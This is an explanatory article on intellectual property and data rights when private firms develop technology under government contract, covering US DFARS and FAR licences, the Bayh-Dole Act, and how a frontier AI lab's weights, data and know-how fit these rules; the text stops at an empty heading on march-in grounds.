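# Intellectual property and data rights when private firms develop technology under government contract

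## What can be owned in a contracted project, and what do background and foreground mean?

Governments pay private firms to develop technology they cannot buy ready-made, from aircraft and medicines to software. Intellectual property (IP) law gives creators legal control over inventions, written work, code and confidential information. A government contract divides that control between the firm and the public body paying it by setting who owns the result, who may use it and who may pass it on. These terms tend to matter most after the work is finished, when the government wants repairs, upgrades or a second supplier and the firm wants to sell the same technology elsewhere.

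Suppose a transport ministry pays a firm to add rail journeys to the firm's computer model of road traffic. The UK Government's *Intellectual Property Rights Guidance Note* (2023), written for civil servants who work in procurement, uses a transport model to explain how the IP in such a project is classified. Background IP is what a party created before the contract or independently of it, here the road model. Foreground IP is what the parties create in performing the contract, here the rail component. If an outsider owned the road model, it would be third-party IP, and the firm would need the owner's permission to use it in the project. If the firm built a cycling model with its own money during the project, lawyers might call that "sideground". Contracts sometimes treat sideground as background, provided that no contract money paid for it.

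"Background" and "foreground" describe where something came from, not who owns it. The creator usually keeps ownership of background, while foreground may go to the supplier or the state, depending on what they agreed.

### Patents, copyright and trade secrets

A patent protects the way an invention works. Its owner can stop others from making, using or selling the invention, even if they invented it independently. A patent exists only once a patent office grants it, and the applicant has to publish a description of the invention to get it. Patents are national, so a firm may hold one in Britain and none in the United States. Protection ends after a fixed term, usually twenty years from filing, or earlier if the owner stops paying renewal fees or a court finds that the invention was not new.

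Copyright protects recorded works such as reports, drawings, films and computer programs. It arises automatically when the author fixes the work in material form, with no application. It covers the expression but not the idea, so a rival may write different code that does the same job. The owner keeps copyright until the term expires, which takes decades, or until they sign it away. According to the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), contractors generally keep the copyright in noncommercial software they write for the defence department unless they agree to assign it.

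A trade secret is information, such as a formula, process or design, that is not generally known and may give a company an advantage over competitors. It needs no registration and has no expiry date, but protection lasts only while the information stays secret. UpCounsel's *Intellectual Property In Government Contracts* quotes the US Supreme Court's holding in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a holder who discloses the data to others loses the property interest in them. Disclosure in confidence does not have this effect. Contractors often have to show the government their secrets in order to do the work, so they mark the documents "proprietary". DISA warns that a US official who discloses material marked in this way risks a fine, prison and dismissal.

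One product can carry all three kinds of protection. The firm might patent its method for predicting rail journeys, hold copyright in the code and keep its calibration settings secret.

### Title, licence and possession

Title is legal ownership. A licence is the owner's permission to use what they own, on terms both sides agree. Under an exclusive licence, only the licensee may use the IP, and even the owner is excluded. Under a sole licence, the owner may still use the IP but may not license anyone else, and under a non-exclusive licence the owner may license as many others as it likes. Possession means having the file, machine or material. A party often has title, a licence or possession without the other two.

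The patent on an invention, a licence to use it and the physical thing itself can each be held by a different party. In *University of South Florida Board of Trustees v. United States* (2024), the university owned a patent on mice with two added genes that gave them signs of Alzheimer's disease unusually early. The Jackson Laboratory was breeding and using such mice for the government, and the university sued the United States for infringement. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases, ruled against the university. Public money had helped to pay for the invention, so federal law gave the government a licence, which also covered anyone working on its behalf.

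Most US government contracts produce the same split between title and licence. The creator generally remains the owner throughout, and the government does not become an owner even when it acquires "unlimited rights", its broadest standard licence, according to the US Department of Defense's guidebook for its buyers (DoD, 2025). Buyers elsewhere have more choice. One of the UK Government's model clauses gives the Crown (the British state) sole ownership and lets the supplier use the new IP only for the contract itself. Another leaves ownership with the supplier and gives the Crown rights that extend across the wider public sector. For most practical purposes, the second clause serves a public body nearly as well as the first, which is why British officials learn that the right to use IP often matters more than owning it.

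Title can also pass to the government later. The law firm Osler notes that under standard Canadian conditions, a supplier can lose ownership of its foreground if the government terminates the contract for default. A British example clause for small-business research contracts gives the contractor title but lets the authority demand it back if the contractor has not exploited the IP commercially after about three years and is not making its best efforts to do so.

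### How contracts sort the rights

Contracts use four tests, usually in combination: who paid for the thing, who created it, when, and whether the firm delivered it.

In American defence procurement, the larger the public share of the development cost, the wider the government's licence, although this rule largely does not apply to some material, such as operating and maintenance instructions. The reasoning is that a firm that funded all the development took all the risk of failure, so it can restrict what its customers do with the result. If the government paid for everything, it should not have to buy the same work again.

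European and Canadian contracts put more weight on who did the work. A typical European grant clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Ownership of the foreground*, gives ownership of foreground to the participant whose work generated it. Under the European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), the model grant agreement for the EU research programme Horizon Europe, the funder does not obtain ownership of the results, however much it paid. Canada's federal government also leaves foreground with the contractor by default, because it considers private firms best at commercialising it. The Government of Canada's *Implementation Guide* (2023) adds that the Crown can require a licence for its own purposes and can take ownership under listed exceptions.

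Definitions of background differ on timing. Under the European Commission's Horizon Europe definition, background must be something that a participant held before joining the agreement and that the project needs. ESA's *What is Background Intellectual Property?* sets a looser rule for the European Space Agency's contracts, under which background may be created before or during the contract, as long as it arises outside it. Suppose the traffic firm finishes its self-funded cycling model halfway through the project, and the project turns out to need it. Under the ESA definition the model is background, and in a fully funded contract the agency may use it free of charge, but only for that contract. Under the Horizon Europe definition it is not background, because the firm did not have it at the start, and it is hard to call it a result of the project either. A contract that copied the Horizon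 Europe wording might therefore have no rule for the model, which would be a serious gap for an AI company that keeps training new models while a public project runs.

Paying for development does not entitle the government to receive the files later, a point DoD lists among those its own staff commonly misunderstand. The contract must order each item, and until it does, the rights that come from funding are "useless". DoD's *Better Buying Power*, a two-page leaflet from 2014, also cautions that mere access to data may not protect the government's interests. Files delivered without a licence are likewise of no value to the agency.

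The tests can produce different results for the same invention, as they did in the mouse case. The first mice with both genes were born at the University of South Florida in August 1996. A federal health research grant began at the end of September, but the money went to the Mayo Clinic, where the two inventors were moving. The mice stayed in Florida to age, and tissue analysis there in April 1997 showed that they developed the disease early. The university and Mayo did not sign their subcontract until November 1997, and it took effect only from September 1997. If the test is the date of that contract, the invention looks like the university's background because it was finished months earlier.

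Judged by who funded the work, the invention was foreground. Federal law gives the government a licence to any invention that a contractor conceives, or "first actually reduce[s] to practice", in federally funded work. Actual reduction to practice means building a working example and recognising that it works for its purpose. Nobody could recognise that this invention worked until April 1997, and grant funds eventually paid for that month's analysis. The trial court found that the university had been working since October 1996 under an implied contract, a tacit understanding that the money would come, and the Federal Circuit upheld the government's licence. A firm may therefore be wrong to assume that work done before it signs a contract is background, at least where public money later reimburses that work.

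### What a frontier AI lab would bring or create

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its assets don't fit neatly into the old categories. In *AI Deals Call for Tailored Approach to Address Hidden Risks*, the law firm Katten warns corporate buyers that a schedule of registered rights seldom answers the main IP questions about an AI system, because so much of the value is in things nobody registers, such as model weights.

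| Asset | What it is | Likely place in a public project |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, images, code and other material from which a model learns | Mostly background or third-party; the government may add its own |
| Training code | The software that prepares the data and runs the training | Background, plus whatever the lab writes for the project |
| Base weights | The numbers, set by training, that determine how a general model behaves before anyone adapts it | Background, unless the project pays for the training |
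| Fine-tuned weights | The numbers after further training for a particular customer or task | Created in the project, starting from the base weights |
| Evaluation results | Scores and records from tests of what the model can do and how it fails | Some of each |
| Usage logs | Records of what users asked and how the model responded | Created once officials start using the model |
| Know-how | Practical knowledge, much of it unwritten, such as how to rescue a training run that is going wrong | Background that grows during the project |

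Several of these overlap. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) divides training data into a company's own data, data licensed from others, public data (often scraped from the web) and synthetic data generated by AI systems. The company's own data includes material from users and operations, so usage logs can later become training data. Training also changes the model's weights, and the law firm Sidley (2026) notes that the model then runs without the original data. If a ministry's files were used for training, getting them back at the end of a contract does not remove their effect on the model.

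Private companies have already had to divide such assets by contract, and rights to know-how can end on a different date from rights to weights. Under the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, as described by OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032. Its rights to "research", meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, end in 2030 or when an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. The agreement expressly excludes model architecture, weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models from the research category, but includes models meant only for internal use. An amendment of April 2026, announced in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, kept the 2032 date for models and products but made the licence non-exclusive.

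### What the two sides want

The government wants to use what it paid for, to be able to hire someone else next time, and sometimes to control where the technology goes. The US Congress does not want the defence department to pay "more than once for the same work". If the department lacks the files or the rights to open a later contract to competition, it ends up in "vendor lock", stuck with one supplier that can charge more and has less reason to improve the product. The department also wants to avoid depending on a single AI supplier, and said in June 2026 that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). A state may also want title so that it can control the technology. British guidance recommends Crown ownership where, for example, detailed drawings could threaten national security in the wrong hands.

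A firm wants to keep the rights to technology it sells to other customers. The UK Government observes that a supplier often does not much mind the department using its IP but fears that competitors will see it. If the state insists on owning everything, the supplier may raise its price, hold back its best ideas or not bid. Where a government gets broader rights in foreground than in background, a contractor that fails to keep the two separate may give the government those broader rights in its background too, according to A&O Shearman's *Investors pay close attention to unique treatment of IP in defense contracts*. The pressure on contractors is growing, at least in American defence work, where Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* tells them to expect demands for wider rights and more deliverables.

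Separating old work from new is feasible when the new part is a separate component, like the rail add-on. It is much harder with software that runs on the supplier's own servers, because the old and new code form a single whole. The British advice in that case is to leave ownership with the supplier and negotiate a licence. Fine-tuning can blend old and new even more thoroughly, since it often changes the base model's own weights.

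## What may the US government do with software and data it paid for?

American contractors normally keep title to the software and data they produce, and the government takes a licence. Two sets of rules determine how broad that licence is. Most civilian agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Under *Patents, Data, and Copyrights* in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), defence department buyers use the supplement's rules on data and software instead of the FAR's. Separate patent clauses cover inventions.

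Buyers at the defence department (now also called the Department of War) have used a rewritten version of the supplement since 1 February 2026, when the department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* took effect. The rewrite merged and renumbered clauses but kept the same types of licence.

"Data rights" are the government's licences to two kinds of recorded information, technical data and computer software. Technical data means scientific or technical records, such as drawings, test reports and manuals. Computer software means programs and source code, along with the algorithms, formulae and design details that would let someone recreate them. It does not include databases. Neither definition covers skills that an engineer has never written down, and it is not obvious how to classify model weights.

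### What each licence allows

*Rights in Technical Data* (2025), a standard DFARS clause numbered 252.227-7013, gives the government a royalty-free, worldwide, non-exclusive and irrevocable licence. The contractor keeps every right it does not grant. Another clause, 252.227-7014, covers software in older contracts. Together, the clauses create four standard licences and let the parties negotiate others.

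| Licence | When the government gets it | What officials may do | What they may let outsiders do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Public money paid for all the development, or the material is of a type that always carries these rights, such as a user manual | Anything, including publication | Anything, including commercial use |
| Government purpose rights | Public and private money both paid | Anything within the government | Use it for US government purposes, such as bidding for a contract, but not commercially |
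| Limited rights (technical data) | Private money paid for all the development | Use, copy and change it within the government, but not manufacture from it | Very little without the contractor's written permission; the exceptions include emergency repairs |
| Restricted rights (noncommercial software) | Private money paid for all the development | Run it on one computer at a time, keep back-up copies and modify it | Specified jobs only, such as fixing faults or making it work with other programs |
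| Specifically negotiated rights | The two sides agree to change the standard terms | Whatever they agree, but never less than limited or restricted rights | Whatever they agree, above the same minimum |

Unlimited rights give the government almost as much freedom as an owner would have. The contractor can still sell the software, but it cannot stop officials from giving a copy to a competitor, and if they publish the code, any trade secret in it is lost. Government purpose rights also let officials share the code with a competitor, but only for government work and only after the competitor agrees to keep it confidential.

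Limited rights have a few exceptions. Officials may show the data to firms that give the government independent advice on running a programme, if those firms are not affiliated with the contractor or its direct competitors. Officials may also show some of the data to a foreign government for evaluation or information, but never detailed manufacturing data. The government must notify the contractor in each case.

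Restricted rights reflect an older way of using software, with a program installed on a single machine. Unless the contract provides otherwise, only one terminal or processor may access the program at a time. An agency may pass the program to another agency without asking the contractor, but it has to destroy its own copies. An agency that wanted to offer privately developed software to thousands of staff over a network would need to negotiate broader rights.

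Under DFARS's *Government rights*, the contractor does not have to grant more rights than the standard licence provides, and the government does not have to accept fewer. Officials who want more than limited rights so that they can hold a competition should generally negotiate only when they expect competition to save more than the extra rights cost. They should first consider alternatives, such as reverse engineering the part or asking the contractor to qualify a second supplier.

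Some technical data carry unlimited rights whoever paid for the development. They include:

- "form, fit, and function" data, which describe a part's dimensions, interfaces and performance well enough for a buyer to find a substitute;
- information needed to install, operate or maintain the product, or to train people on it, except detailed manufacturing or process data;
- studies and test results, if the contract specifically called for the study or test;
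- anything the contractor has already released without restrictions.

The government also gets unlimited rights in any manual that a contractor must deliver with its software, even if the firm paid for the whole program itself and keeps the code under restricted rights. The firm cannot control who reads the manual. In a recent rule, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2024) kept manuals as a separate item on the unlimited-rights list, although one commenter asked to remove that item and a small-business contractor might reasonably object that its own investment paid for its manuals. Congress had already given the government unlimited rights in technical data needed for operation, maintenance, installation or training, which includes user manuals.

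### How the funding test works

To apply the funding test, officials need to know when the product was "developed". A physical item is developed once it exists and people skilled in the field would see a high probability that it will work as intended. A computer program is developed once someone has run it successfully and tested it enough to show that it can reasonably be expected to do its job. It does not have to be ready for sale. A physical item does not have to meet patent law's test of actual reduction to practice, which decided the mouse case, so it might be "developed" under data rights rules before an invention in it is complete under patent law.

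Whether a program already worked when the contract began can matter a great deal to a firm that brings in a half-finished product. If it did, its development was entirely privately funded. If it did not, and the firm charged the remaining work to the contract, the funding was mixed.

Development is "exclusively at private expense" if the firm charged all the costs to indirect cost pools or to something other than a government contract. An indirect cost pool is overhead that a firm spreads across its customers, and it often includes the firm's own research budget. That research counts as private even if the government reimburses part of the overhead through the prices it pays. If the firm charges some of the development directly to a government contract and the rest to overhead or its own funds, the funding is mixed. The definitions set no minimum share, so the government gets the same licence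 whether its contract pays for a tenth of the cost or nine-tenths.

A firm cannot turn a publicly funded project into one with mixed funding by overspending. If it agrees to develop a program for a fixed $10 million and the work costs $12 million, the extra $2 million does not count in deciding who funded the development.

Officials should apply this test to the smallest part of the product they can practicably separate. For software, DFARS's *Computer Software, Computer Software Documentation, and Associated Rights* gives the example of a subroutine that performs a specific function. This rule, usually called segregability, prevents a small public contribution to one feature from widening the government's licence to the whole program. It can also help the government, because a firm can't narrow the licence to a publicly funded program by adding one privately funded module.

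Contractors that deliver restricted material have to keep evidence that justifies the restriction. In practice, they need cost records that match the structure of the code. If engineers charged their time to "the program" and nobody can tell which parts the contract paid for, the firm will struggle to show that any single part was privately funded. The same problem arises if there is no practical way to separate the privately funded code from the government-funded code.

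### When government purpose rights begin and end

Government purpose rights last five years unless the parties negotiate another period. Under the DFARS clause, the period begins when the parties execute the contract, subcontract, modification or option that required the development, although secondary guides give different starting dates. When the period ends, the government's licence becomes unlimited.

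The contractor may therefore get much less than five years of commercial advantage. If the work takes three years, the firm has two years of sales before the government may give the code to a commercial rival, and if it takes six, the period expires before the product is finished. A later modification or option that requires new development starts a separate period for that development, so the government can gain unlimited rights to different parts of one system on different dates.

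The 2025 regulations advised officials to agree to a longer period when five years would not give the firm enough time to commercialise the result. They also allowed the parties to change the period at any time before delivery, without requiring either side to give anything in return. Firms developing slow, expensive technology have good reason to ask for a longer period before they sign, while they can still refuse the contract.

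Small businesses get better terms under two federal research programmes, Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer. Under the 2024 rule, the government has only limited or restricted rights in most of the software and data these businesses produce for twenty years from the award of the contract. After that, it has government purpose rights permanently. The Department of Defense previously used a five-year protection period, which could be extended, after which the government had unlimited rights.

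### What counts as a government purpose abroad

A "government purpose" is any activity to which the US government is a party. The definition expressly covers competitive procurement, cooperative agreements with international or multinational defence organisations, and sales or transfers to foreign governments or international organisations. It excludes commercial use.

If the US government paid for part of a system, it may be able to share the software with an ally in a joint programme without asking the firm that owns it. But Department of War rules require any release abroad to comply with export controls and other national security law. If the material carries restrictions, the foreign recipient must also accept confidentiality terms like those that bind an American contractor.

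The ally's rights after the transfer are less clear. The licence lets recipients use the material for *United States* government purposes. A transfer to the ally is such a purpose, but the definition does not expressly cover every later use the ally might want to make for itself. An international project that depended on the software would be wise to agree on those uses with the owner at the start.

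### The civilian rule

Civilian agencies normally use a different clause, FAR 52.227-14, under which the government's rights depend less on funding and more on when and where the work was done. The government has unlimited rights in all data, including software, "first produced" in performing the contract.

The FAR has no standard equivalent of the DFARS's government purpose rights or their five-year period. If a firm writes a new module during a civilian contract and covers half the cost itself, the government ordinarily gets unlimited rights immediately, because the firm first produced the module in performing the contract. Under the DFARS, the government would start with government purpose rights. Agencies have traditionally been able to accept lesser rights under the FAR when the contractor makes a substantial contribution and the two sides' contributions are hard to separate, but the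 contractor has to get the agency to agree.

The clause gives the firm more control over what it developed privately. The contractor may withhold qualifying private data and software and deliver form, fit and function data instead, unless the agency has added wording that lets it demand the withheld material. A civilian agency that wants the firm's existing source code therefore has to arrange for it in the contract.

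The FAR treats copyright separately. A contractor may claim copyright in an article for a technical or academic journal without permission, but under the basic clause it needs written permission to claim copyright in software first produced under the contract. If the agency agrees, the government and people working on its behalf are licensed to copy, adapt, and publicly perform or display the software. Unlike the equivalent licence for reports and other data, the software licence does not let the government distribute copies to the public.

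Permission to claim copyright is therefore valuable to the contractor, because without it the agency could post the finished code on the internet for anyone to download. A contractor that has permission controls public distribution and can still sell the code, even though the government can use it and have another contractor improve it.

### Commercial software comes with the seller's licence

Software that is already on the market is treated differently. For commercial software, the defence department takes the licence that the seller normally offers the public, unless that licence conflicts with federal procurement law or does not meet users' needs. Under the DFARS, the government has "only the rights specified in the license". Civilian agencies also generally start from the seller's usual terms.

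The definition of commercial software is broad. It covers software developed or regularly used for non-governmental purposes that a firm has sold, licensed or offered to the public. It also covers software that will be on the market in time for delivery, and software that needs only "minor modification" to meet the government's requirements. A frontier lab that sold an agency the same software it sells to companies would therefore start from its own standard terms.

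If officials need more rights, they have to negotiate them and list them in the contract. They may not force a seller to give up rights in commercial software, or to provide technical information that it does not normally give to customers, unless that information documents modifications made at public expense.

A separate clause, DFARS 252.227-7015, covers technical data about commercial *products*, such as drawings of an engine sold to airlines. Officials may use such data within the government, but they may not use them to manufacture more of the product, and they need the contractor's permission for most outside uses. If public money paid for part of the product's development, the noncommercial clause and its funding test apply to the data about that part. The Department of War rules do not extend this split to commercial software. The seller's licence remains the starting point for software,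 so the government's rights can depend heavily on whether a change made for the government was "minor" or produced something that no longer counts as commercial.

### A right to use is not a right to receive

A licence does not entitle an agency to receive the files, so the agency must order each item in the contract. It usually does this on a form called a contract data requirements list, which sets each item's format and delivery date. Defence policy is to price each item separately where practicable and to acquire only the data and rights the agency needs, so officials cannot order everything as a precaution.

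If the contract includes a deferred ordering clause, the government may still order data or software generated under the contract until three years after it accepts the last of the other goods, or three years after termination if that is later. "Generated" means first created in performing the contract, so the clause does not cover a program that the firm finished years earlier, even if the new software cannot run without it.

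#### Lists and markings

Before winning a defence contract, a firm must list the data and software it intends to deliver with restrictions, and explain why. If the list is missing or incomplete, the firm gets a chance to correct it, but becomes ineligible for the contract if it doesn't. Officials may consider the restrictions when they compare bids, but they may not bar a firm from offering restricted material.

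The firm then has to mark the restricted files with the prescribed wording. Under the DFARS clause, the government presumptively has unlimited rights in technical data delivered without a restrictive marking. The firm has six months to ask for permission to add the marking, and it has to show that the omission was inadvertent and that the restriction is justified. Even if it succeeds, it cannot hold the government liable for releasing the data in the meantime.

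The government may also reject a marking that a contractor puts on its data. In *Boeing Co. v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2020), Boeing delivered data for the F-15 fighter in which the Air Force had unlimited rights. It added a notice telling people outside the government not to use the data without permission from Boeing or the government. The Air Force rejected the notice because it was not one of the markings that the DFARS authorised.

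The Federal Circuit disagreed with the Air Force's reading of the rule. It held that the list of authorised markings applied only to markings that restricted the government's own rights, so the rule did not automatically forbid a notice aimed at everyone else. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether Boeing's notice restricted the government's rights. The ruling gave practical effect to the distinction between title and licence, because Boeing still owned the data and could have good reason to warn outsiders who came across them without the government's authority.

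The Department of Defense later proposed changes to the rules on notices to third parties. It left those changes out of its 2024 rule to give itself more time to consider the many comments it had received.

#### Challenges

Neither the list nor the marking determines the government's rights. The contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, can challenge a restriction if there are reasonable grounds to doubt it. The deadline is usually six years after final payment or delivery, whichever is later, but there is no deadline for challenging a fraudulent claim. The contractor normally has 60 days to respond and can appeal the officer's decision. The government must generally respect the restriction until the appeal is over, although the agency head can make an exception in urgent or compelling circumstances.

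Wanting more rights does not justify a challenge by the government, so officials who want them are supposed to negotiate. For a commercial product, the government also presumes that development was privately funded, and an officer who thinks otherwise has to provide evidence.

This presumption did not protect the contractor in *FlightSafety International v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2025). FlightSafety had placed proprietary notices on drawings for flight simulators and argued that the Air Force could not challenge the notices because private money had funded the development. The Federal Circuit upheld the challenge. The drawings contained information needed for purposes such as operation and maintenance, and the government's rights in that type of information do not depend on who paid for the development. A notice requiring readers to get the company's permission was therefore inconsistent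 with those rights.

The two decisions are compatible. Under *Boeing*, an owner may still assert its rights against third parties, but *FlightSafety* bars it from using a marking to take back rights the regulations have already given the government.

### What the 2025–2026 overhaul changed

In April 2025 a presidential order called for limiting the FAR to provisions required by statute or essential to sound procurement. OMB (2026), the White House's budget office, calls the resulting "Revolutionary FAR Overhaul" the most significant change to the regulation since its creation more than four decades ago. So far, the overhaul has mostly reorganised the data-rights provisions.

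In the first phase of the overhaul, agencies adopted new text through "class deviations", which let officials depart from the published regulation across a whole class of contracts without waiting for a formal rule change. In the second, now under way, the government is putting revised text through the normal process of proposal and public comment. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, by the law firm Wiley, describes the same sequence for the defence supplement.

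In defence contracts, clause 252.227-7989 has replaced the separate clauses for noncommercial data (-7013) and noncommercial software (-7014). Clause -7990 has replaced -7015 for commercial technical data. The funding test, the nominal five-year period and the principle of segregability still apply.

A few changes are more substantive. The main text no longer includes the advice to negotiate a longer period of government purpose rights when a firm needs more time to commercialise, although either side may still ask for one. Officials also now have to negotiate the terms for "special works", meaning material such as films or reports that the government commissions for its own use and may want to own outright, because there is no longer a standard defence clause for them.

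Civilian agencies face a similar change. The revised FAR Part 27 no longer instructs officials to use the standard clauses for special works and existing works, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. The special-works clause is still available, but the existing-works clause has been removed. A civilian agency that wants more control than FAR 52.227-14 provides will have to draft its contracts more carefully.

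The permanent civilian rules are not yet final. According to Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), the government published its first proposals on 23 June 2026 and a second set, including Part 27, on 18 September. Each set had a 30-day comment period, and a final set is due later in the year. The proposals go further than the deviations in some areas, so the final Part 27 could differ from what agencies now use.

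A related proposal would change how officials handle doubts about a contractor's proprietary marking on technical data. The FAR's procurement integrity rules currently refer them to Part 27, which allows the government to return data with unauthorised markings, or ignore the markings, after giving the contractor a chance to justify them. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity Specific Process* explains that the proposal would replace this cross-reference with a separate procedure.

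Defence buyers will keep using their deviation until the department withdraws it or writes it into the permanent regulations. Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* reports that many agencies have already signed contracts on the new terms. Older contracts generally keep the clauses they were signed with, so anyone working out the rights in a particular program should start with the contract, not the latest regulation.

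### One program, three modules

Suppose the US Army hires a firm to provide tablets that run a program for planning supply routes. The parties sign on 1 March 2026 and keep the standard five-year period. The program is noncommercial and has three separable modules. The firm finished the mapping module with its own money in 2024. The Army pays for all of the fuel module, and the two sides share the cost of the forecasting module, which the firm writes during the contract.

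| Module | At signature, March 2026 | Six years later, March 2032 | If a civilian agency had used the basic FAR clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping (private) | Restricted rights will apply on delivery | Still restricted rights, which do not expire | The firm could withhold it unless the contract let the agency order it |
| Fuel (public) | Not yet written; unlimited rights will apply | Unlimited rights | Unlimited rights |
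| Forecasting (mixed) | Not yet written; the five-year period begins | Unlimited rights since March 2031 | Unlimited rights from the start, unless the agency agreed to less |

The firm owns all three modules throughout. In 2029, the Army could give the forecasting module to a competitor to prepare a bid for maintenance work, but the competitor could not put it in a product for haulage companies. By 2032, the Army could authorise that use too. It would still need the firm's agreement to hand over the mapping module for either purpose.

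These answers depend on the firm keeping the modules separate. If it had merged the mapping code into the forecasting code so thoroughly that separating them was impractical, the Army could argue that the combined software was a single product developed with mixed funding. The firm might then lose control of its 2024 work in March 2031, along with the rest of the software.

The Army can also make an expensive mistake by waiting too long to order source code. Suppose the contract called only for the executable program, which runs on the tablets but is hard to read or change, and included a deferred ordering clause. If the Army accepts the last tablet on 1 September 2028 and never terminates the contract, it can order the source code of the fuel and forecasting modules until 1 September 2031. If it first asks in March 2032, it still has unlimited rights in both modules but can no longer use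 that clause to make the firm hand over the source code.

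## Who owns inventions made with federal money, and when can the government force a licence?

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 (35 U.S.C. 200–212), not the clauses on data and software, determines who owns an invention made with federal research money. It lets the recipients of that money keep the patent rights to what they invent. Congress was worried that federally funded inventions would go unused without private investment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024). In return, the government gets a free licence for its own use and "march-in rights", the power to make the owner license someone else.

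The Act applies to "subject inventions", which are inventions that a contractor conceives or first shows to work during a federally funded project, as in the mouse case. If an AI lab thinks of a cheaper training method before its contract but first shows that it works in tests the government pays for, the method is a subject invention. "Contractor" includes recipients of grants and cooperative agreements, though some other government agreements fall outside the Act.

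### Title starts with the inventor

Federal funding does not by itself transfer ownership of an invention from the inventor to an employer. The Supreme Court held this in *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), a dispute over a method for measuring HIV in blood. Mark Holodniy, a Stanford researcher, had signed a form in which he would "agree to assign" his inventions to the university. Stanford then sent him to the company Cetus to learn PCR, a technique for copying genetic material. There he signed a visitor's form with the words "do hereby assign", which covered inventions arising from his access to the company. Stanford later patented the HIV method, which federal grants had partly supported, and sued Roche, which had bought Cetus's PCR business.

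The Federal Circuit treated Stanford's wording as a promise to transfer rights later and Cetus's wording as an immediate transfer of future inventions, so Cetus got Holodniy's rights first. Stanford argued that Bayh-Dole automatically gave title to the institution that received the funding. The Supreme Court rejected this by seven votes to two, because the Act lets a contractor "retain" title, which it can do only if it already has title.

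Federal regulations now require contractors to get written assignments from their technical staff. A form signed by a visiting researcher can still cause the same problem, so a lab that lends researchers to a public project should check what they sign when they arrive.

### How a contractor keeps title

A contractor that holds the inventor's rights has to take several steps to keep them. The standard deadlines are:

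| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Disclose the invention to the agency | Two months after the inventor reports it in writing to the contractor's patent staff |
| Elect, in writing, to keep title | Two years after disclosure, or sooner if a publication or sale has started the clock on the right to patent |
| File a first patent application | One year after election, or sooner for the same reason |
| Replace a provisional application with a full one | Ten months after the provisional filing |
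| File in other countries | Generally ten months after the first application |

The patent must state that federal money supported the invention. The contractor must also report on its efforts to commercialise the invention, and the law firm Duane Morris says this reporting can be "very granular". Most of this information goes through iEdison, a government database. In a 2026 review of invention disclosures, GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that agencies still received some incomplete reports, partly because contractors may use their own formats.

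If a contractor fails to disclose an invention or elect title on time, the agency may demand title. The agency once had only 60 days after learning of the failure to do so, but a 2018 rule removed that limit.

Campbell Plastics, a small company that developed a gas mask for the US Army, lost its patent because it did not submit the invention disclosure its contract required. It had described parts of the invention only in drawings and progress reports. The Army took title, and the Federal Circuit upheld the decision in 2004. Failing to disclose an invention properly can therefore put a contractor's ownership at greater risk than march-in, which no agency has ever used.

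The government has a non-exclusive, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to use the invention anywhere in the world, and an agency does not have to prove any wrongdoing to rely on that licence. Other companies may use the invention on the government's behalf, but the licence does not let them sell it to the public.

The Act also favours US manufacturing. An owner may grant an exclusive licence to use or sell the invention in the United States only if the licensee agrees to make the resulting products substantially there. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) notes that the funding agency can waive this condition if the owner has tried and failed to find a suitable licensee, or if domestic manufacture is not commercially feasible. The rule is harder to apply to an AI model than to a battery, because it is hard to say where a company "manufactures" a model that it trains in one country and runs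 in several others.

### Large firms have the same rights on a weaker footing

The Act itself lets small businesses, universities and other non-profit organisations keep title to their inventions. President Reagan extended the policy to large firms in a memorandum of February 1983, telling agencies to treat all contractors in substantially the same way, as far as the law allowed. He repeated the instruction in Executive Order 12591 of April 1987, telling agencies to grant title to contractors "regardless of size" in exchange for royalty-free government use.

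A large AI company's ownership of its inventions rests on this presidential policy and the company's own contract, because Congress did not make the policy a statutory right for large firms. A president could therefore change the policy for future contracts without asking Congress. The government's two main rights, its licence and march-in rights, are statutory, and every funding agreement under the Act must include them, whatever the contractor's size.

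Contract clauses generally impose the other duties, such as disclosure and the manufacturing preference, on large firms. These clauses can be stricter than the rules for universities. Before the 2026 overhaul, for example, the defence department's clause for large businesses gave them eight months, rather than two years, to elect title. The 1983 memorandum also lets an agency waive some duties when it needs to attract an exceptionally well-qualified contractor, which a leading AI lab would probably claim to be. The agency still cannot waive the licence or march-in rights that the statute requires.

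The qualification "as far as the law allowed" matters because older statutes give the Department of Energy and NASA title to inventions that large firms make under their contracts, unless the agency waives it. A large AI company could therefore expect to keep title under an Army contract but have to request a waiver under an Energy Department contract.

### Exceptions for strategic projects

An agency may restrict or remove a contractor's right to keep title in "exceptional circumstances", if it finds that this would better serve the Act's objectives. It must justify the decision in writing, and the contractor can challenge it. In 2021 the Department of Energy invoked the exception across its science and energy programmes to impose stronger US-manufacturing requirements. An agency in charge of a strategic AI programme might use the same power to keep all the programme's patents in government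 hands, but it would have to explain why this served a law meant to promote commercial use.

The exception for government-owned facilities covers only inventions from the naval nuclear propulsion and weapons-related programmes at Energy Department facilities that contractors operate. Training a model on a government supercomputer would not by itself trigger it. Separate exceptions let intelligence agencies protect the security of their activities, and let agencies deny title to contractors that have no place of business in the United States or are under a foreign government's control.

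In an international project, the standard licence covers use by or for the United States but not its partners' use for their own purposes. The Act allows a funding agreement to give the government whatever additional rights it needs to meet its obligations under a treaty or other international arrangement, including military agreements on weapons development. These can include the right to have foreign patents assigned. The agency has to write these rights into the funding agreement, so it should know what it has promised its partners before it signs with the contractor.

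### The four grounds for march-in

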